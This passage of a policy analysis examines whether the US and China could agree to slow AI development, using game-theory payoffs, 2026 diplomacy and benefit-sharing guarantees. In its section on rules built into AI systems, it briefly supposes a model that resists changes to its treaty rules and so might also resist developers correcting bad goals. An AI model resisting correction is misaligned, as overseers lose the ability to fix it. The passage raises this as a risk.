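A's lead over B changes what B can infer from A's restraint, because a state that is far ahead may accept the same limit as its rival simply because it expects to win anyway. Suppose being first is worth 80, and A's larger chip stock gives it an 80% chance of being first if both hold back and a 90% chance if it accelerates alone. Accelerating alone would then gain A only 0.1 × 80 = 8, less than the shared loss of 10, so A would be content with an equal limit. B would be tempted to cheat, since raising its chance from 20% to 40% by accelerating alone would gain it 16.

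Repetition made matters worse in Root's model, but here it helps while AGI seems far off. In an ordinary repeated game with no known last round, a country can deter cheating by threatening to race from then on. In Abraham and colleagues' model, however, the game ends when somebody reaches AGI, so the threat deters less as AGI becomes more likely. Suppose that in every round without AGI, each country earns 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that cheats alone earns 5. Let the shared cost be 10.

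| Chance of AGI in each round | Value of holding back | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87 | 65 |
| 50% | 63 | 63 |
| 70% | 61 | 66 |

A and B would therefore find it easier to agree on a limit years before AGI than in the final months before it, when A would be most tempted to strike.

These results depend heavily on how leaders rank the outcomes. *Against racing to AGI* gives the ranking that supporters of a race assume: 4 if a state races alone, 3 if neither state races, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this ranking because they think racing endangers the winner too and a state can influence whether its rival races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also allows that the costs of superintelligence may exceed the benefits of winning, and looks for the point at which a moratorium serves a state's own interest.

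A government that accepted such a ranking would still need a way to know what its rival was doing. In every version of the game by Abraham and colleagues, a country wants to accelerate if it believes the other will.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to

American policy is to stay ahead. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Even CNAS, which favors more talks with China, advises Washington to make sure American technology doesn't help China develop AI.

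During Xi's state visit to the United States in September, the two governments did agree to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). Berkowitz noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By mid-November, no public statement had explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). On the night of a strike, A could use such a channel to explain itself privately, and B could use it to ask for proof of a halt.

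Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on minimum guardrails for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. This restricts how armies use AI but not what either country can train. Compliance is also very hard to check, since a rival can't see whether an officer made a decision or merely approved what the software proposed.

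The US-China dialogue includes exchanges on testing models before release, but no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). When Washington proposed the alert system in September, it kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). So the United States offered to warn China about accidents while continuing to restrict its access to chips.

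Xi has pressed harder than Trump for joint safeguards. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts Xi's appeal in Shenzhen with Trump's opposition to global rules that might constrain AI. But Xi can urge coordination without offering to stop China's own training runs, and China has an obvious interest in slowing the United States, which has far more chips.

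### Proposals to slow American AI

Some Americans have proposed slowing their own country's AI program. A slowdown would matter more to a rival than another promise about incidents, but none of the proposals is law.

| Policy or proposal | Would it bind the home program? | Could a rival verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| US policy of keeping the lead | No | There is no limit to verify |
| US–China agreements of 2026 | Only in major military decisions | Hardly at all |
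| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | No | Not yet, since it sets no limit |
| Amodei's plan | Yes, if Congress passed it | Only with access to the evaluators' findings |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Yes, and most tightly | Partly, because the law would be public and large sites are hard to hide |

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories can't commit their employers to a limit, let alone the US government, but the tools they want might one day make a mutual limit possible.

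Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His proposed legislation would put evaluators inside the leading labs and let the government block risky training. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Over four generations, the waits would total eight to 12 months, a real sacrifice in a close race. But Amodei opposes a general pause, and the American government would decide which training to block. Chinese analysts would have to trust American evaluators unless Washington let them see the results.

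The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, comes closest to a halt. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. A rival could rely more on a ban than on a presidential policy, which can be reversed overnight, because Congress would have to vote to repeal the ban. China would still want to know whether classified government projects had stopped too.

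In November, Reason magazine reported, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban might win more votes because it would let ordinary AI development continue. But China would find it much harder to verify than a ban on large training runs.

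## Would promises to share the benefits of AI be believed?

A halt would keep A from pulling further ahead, but it would give B nothing in return for the models it doesn't train. A could add a benefit-sharing guarantee, a promise to give B part of the wealth, technology or control that advanced AI brings. If B believed the promise, losing the race would harm it much less, and it would have less reason to rebuild in secret or retaliate.

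### What A could offer

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), Dennis, Manning and colleagues describe three things a leading state could share: resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money. They add a say in governing AI as a possible fourth.

| Offer | Could A take it back? | Would it help B train its own models? |
|---|---|---|
| Income, such as a share of AI profits or taxes | Yes, by stopping the payments | Only if B spends the money on AI |
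| Access to A's models over the internet | Yes, almost at once | A little, through distillation |
| Computing time in A's data centers | Yes, almost at once | Yes, unless A restricts what B runs |
| Chips, or the technology to make them | Not without another attack | A great deal |
| A vote on what A trains and uses | Yes, by ignoring the vote | No, but B could slow A down |

Income, model access and rented computing would all leave B dependent on A. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country could come to rely on foreign AI for its growth and public services, and that the supplier could then threaten to cut off access unless the country changed its policies. If B's hospitals and ministries ran on A's models, A could hurt B without using military force.

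Chips and know-how would give B power of its own, but they would also undo the delay. If the strike cut B's stock from 400,000 chips to 200,000, a gift of 200,000 would restore its original stock. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology encourages the trailing state to race, because it has a better chance of winning. A could supply chips that can run only existing models, or check what B does with rented ones. But the hardware controls needed to restrict chips this way require much more research, and B would have to accept A's supervision.

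AI that defends computer networks would make B safer without speeding up its training runs. But it would also make B's data centers harder to sabotage, so A might not want to share it.

Most research on benefit sharing is about countries with little AI industry. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, treats sharing as an incentive for countries behind the frontier to join. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) stresses that many countries need infrastructure investment before they can benefit from AI, and argues that partnerships among states and international bodies can achieve more than markets alone. B already has data centers and engineers, and it cares more about security and standing than about aid.

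Dennis and colleagues briefly consider rivals. They suggest that a dominant United States might offer competitors restricted, conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would survive. They expect such a program to face greater political and security problems than aid to poorer countries. Even that aid is hard to sustain. In 2023, only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the UN target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid. A's voters would probably be less willing to support aid to a country their government had just bombed.

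### How much trust B would need

Suppose that the full benefits of winning the race are worth 100. If B defies A and keeps going, it has a 30% chance of winning and pays 10 in damage and extra expense, so defiance is worth

0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20.

Suppose A offers B 40% of the benefits of AI if B holds back. If B thinks A will keep this promise with probability q, and that it will get nothing if A breaks it, its expected share from accepting is 40q%. If B expects a 20% share from refusing, it gains by accepting only if q is above 50%.

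| Change to the example | Trust B needs |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A offers 60% | 33% |
| B's chance of winning by defiance is 40% | 75% |
| Defiance costs B 20 | 25% |
| B values a secure 40% share at 50, because the first part matters most | 40% |

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* similarly models the choice between racing and a moratorium, with payoffs that depend on uncertainty, a state's capacity and the size of the winner's advantage.

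The earlier illustrations suggest roughly how much B might trust A's promise. After the strike, B put the chance that A sought dominance at 56%. It also thought there was a 40% chance that a sincere A, or a later government, would exploit its lead. The chance that A keeps its promise is then 0.44 × 0.6, or about 26%, so B should refuse. If a convincing step such as a halt cut the 56% to 11%, the chance would rise to 0.89 × 0.6, or about 53%, and B should accept by a small margin.

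A could make its offer more attractive by raising it to 60%, but A would then gain more by breaking its promise, so B might trust the larger offer less.

### Why the winner might keep everything

While nobody knows who will win, both states may sincerely want to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more to a state than a 20% chance of having all of it. The United States and China could therefore both gain by agreeing in advance that the winner would share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty. But once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has that reason to share. A's strike weakens that reason sooner by making the winner easier to guess.

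The main objection to benefit-sharing guarantees is that rivals might not believe them. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do, before gaining a decisive strategic advantage, that would "bindingly constrain its options" afterwards. Rendall and colleagues add that such an advantage could replace the present anarchy among states with a hierarchy. The state at the top would then decide for itself whether it had kept its promises.

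Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two problems. The "power shift problem" is that a penalty large enough to restrain a state today may be trivial once AI has made that state far richer and stronger. The "type shift problem" is that a state's intentions can change, because new leaders take over or the current ones come to like having so much power.

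Gestures that involve large sacrifices don't solve either problem. The aggressive state plans to take everything later, so it has more to gain from calming its rival and would sacrifice at least as much as a sincere state to avoid an attack in the meantime.

Even a sincere gesture may not be enough if B thinks A could change. In Patell and Guest's model, B refrains from a preventive attack of its own only if the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive is no more than

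c / V,

where c is what the conflict would cost B and V is what B would lose if A exploited its advantage. If a limited conflict would cost B 30 and subjugation would cost it 100, B can tolerate a 30% chance. The 40% in the earlier illustration would be too high.

The objection is weaker when A promises only to leave B alone. Delaney notes that even a state certain to win a conflict might lose a lot by fighting it. Subduing China could divert resources from AI-driven growth, sacrifice trade and leave some risk to American cities. Patell and Guest add that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, or may expect it to be temporary, in which case the promise only has to last until the rival catches up. These are good reasons to believe that A might not conquer B, but they do little to show that A would keep handing over 40% of the benefits.

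### Payments and deposits

The simplest remedy is for A to deliver some of the promised benefits early, but the order matters. Suppose A delivers 10 of the promised 40 when B irreversibly gives something up, such as a stock of chips. B now needs 10 + 30q to exceed 20, so its trust, q, only has to be above 33%. If A instead hands over the 10 unconditionally, B can keep it and still defy A. Only the remaining 30 then depends on B's choice, so the trust B needs rises to 67%. Exchanging small transfers for small steps would work better, although B may gradually lose its ability to resume racing while the transfers are still arriving.

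A could also leave a deposit with a third country that it would lose if it broke its promise. In Patell and Guest's model, this works only if the deposit is worth at least as much to A as the gain from cheating, which is 40 here. If AI then makes the benefits ten times as valuable, A would gain 400 by cheating, and a deposit still worth 40 would not stop it.

Their most promising idea is to use chips as the deposit. A would keep many of its chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely for as long as it kept its word. The host could seize or destroy them if A broke it. A might take them back by force, but if the host was ready to destroy them at the first sign of trouble, A would have to move against B and the host at the same time. (Patell and Guest also consider prized historical artifacts, which AI would not make any more plentiful.)

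Giving B shares in A's AI companies would also solve part of the problem, because the shares would gain value as the benefits grew. But B would depend on A's government to respect its ownership. Chinese officials will know that Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022.

OpenAI is a small example of how hard it is to keep such a promise as the potential gains grow. It originally capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. Early in 2025, Dennis and colleagues noted reports that OpenAI planned to abandon this structure to attract investors. It did so that October, though the nonprofit kept a large stake.

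### Joint custody and mutual vulnerability

B would depend less on A's goodwill if it shared control of the most advanced AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposed a global moratorium and a treaty organization whose members would share the benefits of AI and influence over its direction. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested a Frontier AI Collaborative, partly because a neutral group with powerful AI could make falling behind less dangerous.

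A narrower option would be for A and B to encrypt the weights of A's best model and each hold half the key, so that neither could run it alone. B would then have real power over A without gaining the means to train a stronger model itself. But A would still have its researchers, and perhaps a secret copy of the weights, so joint custody would work only if B could also check what A's other data centers were doing.

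B could also enforce A's promise if it were able to punish A for breaking it. Karl Mueller writes in Kreps and colleagues that being vulnerable to punishment can reassure a rival, but only if the rival believes it could do enough damage. Suppose A would gain 40 by breaking its promise, and B could do 400 worth of damage in return. A should keep its promise if it thinks B is more than 10% likely to retaliate.

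If James Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, B's missiles would still protect it from invasion. But B would be very unlikely to start a nuclear war over a missed payment. To enforce the promise, it would need a smaller threat, such as the ability to disable A's data centers, and A would have to leave them exposed. Mueller notes that this would be difficult in the United States, where private companies own most of the infrastructure and much of it has backups.

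### Rules inside the AI systems

If a future government can't bind itself to its promises, perhaps its AI systems could refuse to help break them. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi propose AI agents that follow their users' instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how a model should behave. Delaney's version would also bind successor models.

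Such rules could last longer than a president's promise, but B would have to trust A's engineering as well as its intentions. Developers still can't make models reliably refuse forbidden requests, and anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals cheaply. B would also need to know that A had no secret model without the rule. Even a model that followed the rule could help A design a new material or engine that people later used in a weapon.

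Passing the rule on to every successor would be dangerous because a system that resisted changes to its treaty rules might also resist developers' attempts to correct bad goals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems' ability to make commitments could also enable extortion and brinkmanship. If A can build an AI that is certain to pay B, A can probably build one that is certain to attack B if B refuses a demand.

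For now, the rules could give B some evidence of A's intentions, especially if A let B's experts test the models. They would also somewhat delay and embarrass a government that tried to remove them, but they couldn't guarantee a 40% share.

### Libya and the Iran nuclear deal

Libya gave up its weapons programs in December 2003 and got much of what it had bargained for. The United States lifted most of its sanctions the next year and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006, and Western oil companies returned. After Gaddafi's overthrow in 2011, North Korea's government said the 2003 bargain had been a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it.

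Libya's case could worry B's leaders even if they don't believe the West tricked Gaddafi into giving up his nuclear program. Libya received the money and recognition, but Gaddafi was still killed after Western governments' aims changed. The evidence for a trick is weak, because those governments had spent years improving relations and intervened after Gaddafi threatened the rebels. Libya also might not have had a bomb by 2011 even if it had kept the program, since much of its nuclear equipment was still in crates in 2003.

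The Iran deal failed sooner and more plainly. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium, put about two-thirds of its centrifuges in storage and admitted inspectors. In return, the other parties lifted many sanctions in January 2016. President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the agreed limits. Trump objected that the limits would expire and that the deal didn't cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. Britain, France and Germany tried to preserve the deal, but their companies left Iran for fear of American penalties.

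In 2015, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in a letter that the next president could revoke the nuclear agreement. A's government could make its promise to B more difficult to reverse by putting it in a treaty or a law. But either would be harder to get approved, and a later legislature could still repeal the law.

The Iran nuclear agreement included an automatic penalty. If a party complained of serious violations, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Patell and Guest cite this "snapback" as a precedent for automatic punishments. Britain, France and Germany used it against Iran in 2025. But the United States faced no comparable penalty when it left the agreement, and B would need one that applied to A.

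Iran had one advantage over Libya: it could resume what it had stopped. It began exceeding the limits about a year after the American withdrawal and was enriching uranium to 60% by 2021. B would also benefit from being able to resume its program. If B could return to racing after a betrayal and still expect to get 10, it would need to be only 33% confident that A would keep its promise to accept A's offer. But in AI, the option to resume would lose value every month if A kept moving ahead.

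These cases attract attention because the promises failed, but others have lasted. Kennedy's pledge not to invade Cuba, which helped end the 1962 crisis, survived several changes of president. Washington gave up little by keeping it, and breaking it might have meant war with the Soviet Union. A promise by A to pay B a large share of its wealth would be expensive to keep, and breaking it would not carry a similar risk.

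### An offer made under attack

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller groups the ways to prevent an attack on a country's AI program into three strategies. A state can protect and preempt, by making its program hard to damage or by weakening the attacker first. It can threaten and respond, by making an attack too costly. Or it can reassure and reward, by making peace look more attractive than attacking.

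Mueller wrote for the state that fears an attack, but A could use all three strategies against B's retaliation by guarding its own data centers, threatening to strike again and offering B a share of AI's benefits. Mueller expects states to combine the strategies but warns that they can undermine one another. An attack that B can trace to A suggests that A is preparing for war, and foreign governments usually believe actions over words.

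The threat of further strikes can also lead B to accept an offer that it doesn't believe. Suppose those strikes would cut B's chance of winning by defiance from 30% to 15%. Defiance is then worth 5, and B gains by accepting if it sees more than a 12.5% chance that A will keep its promise. After a second strike, B put the chance that A sought dominance at 70%, which leaves about an 18% chance that A will keep its promise, so B should accept even though it expects A to cheat.

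Those are terms of surrender, whatever A calls them. B would sign because refusing was worse, and it would have good reason to evade the agreement as soon as it could. A might take B's signature as proof that the offer had reassured B, and B's later cheating as proof of bad faith.

A state seeking dominance might make the same offer. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a plan in which the winner of the race uses superintelligence to shut down all other AI programs by force or threats. In exchange, the winner promises not to interfere in other countries' affairs and to share the peaceful benefits.

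B could learn more by comparing the terms A offered before and after the strike. If A offered 40% of the benefits in peacetime and only 25% after destroying B's data centers, it has used the strike to get a better bargain. If it still offers 40%, and begins sharing as B takes its first small steps, B has some reason to think that A wanted only to gain time. A can't pass this test if it made no offer before the strike.
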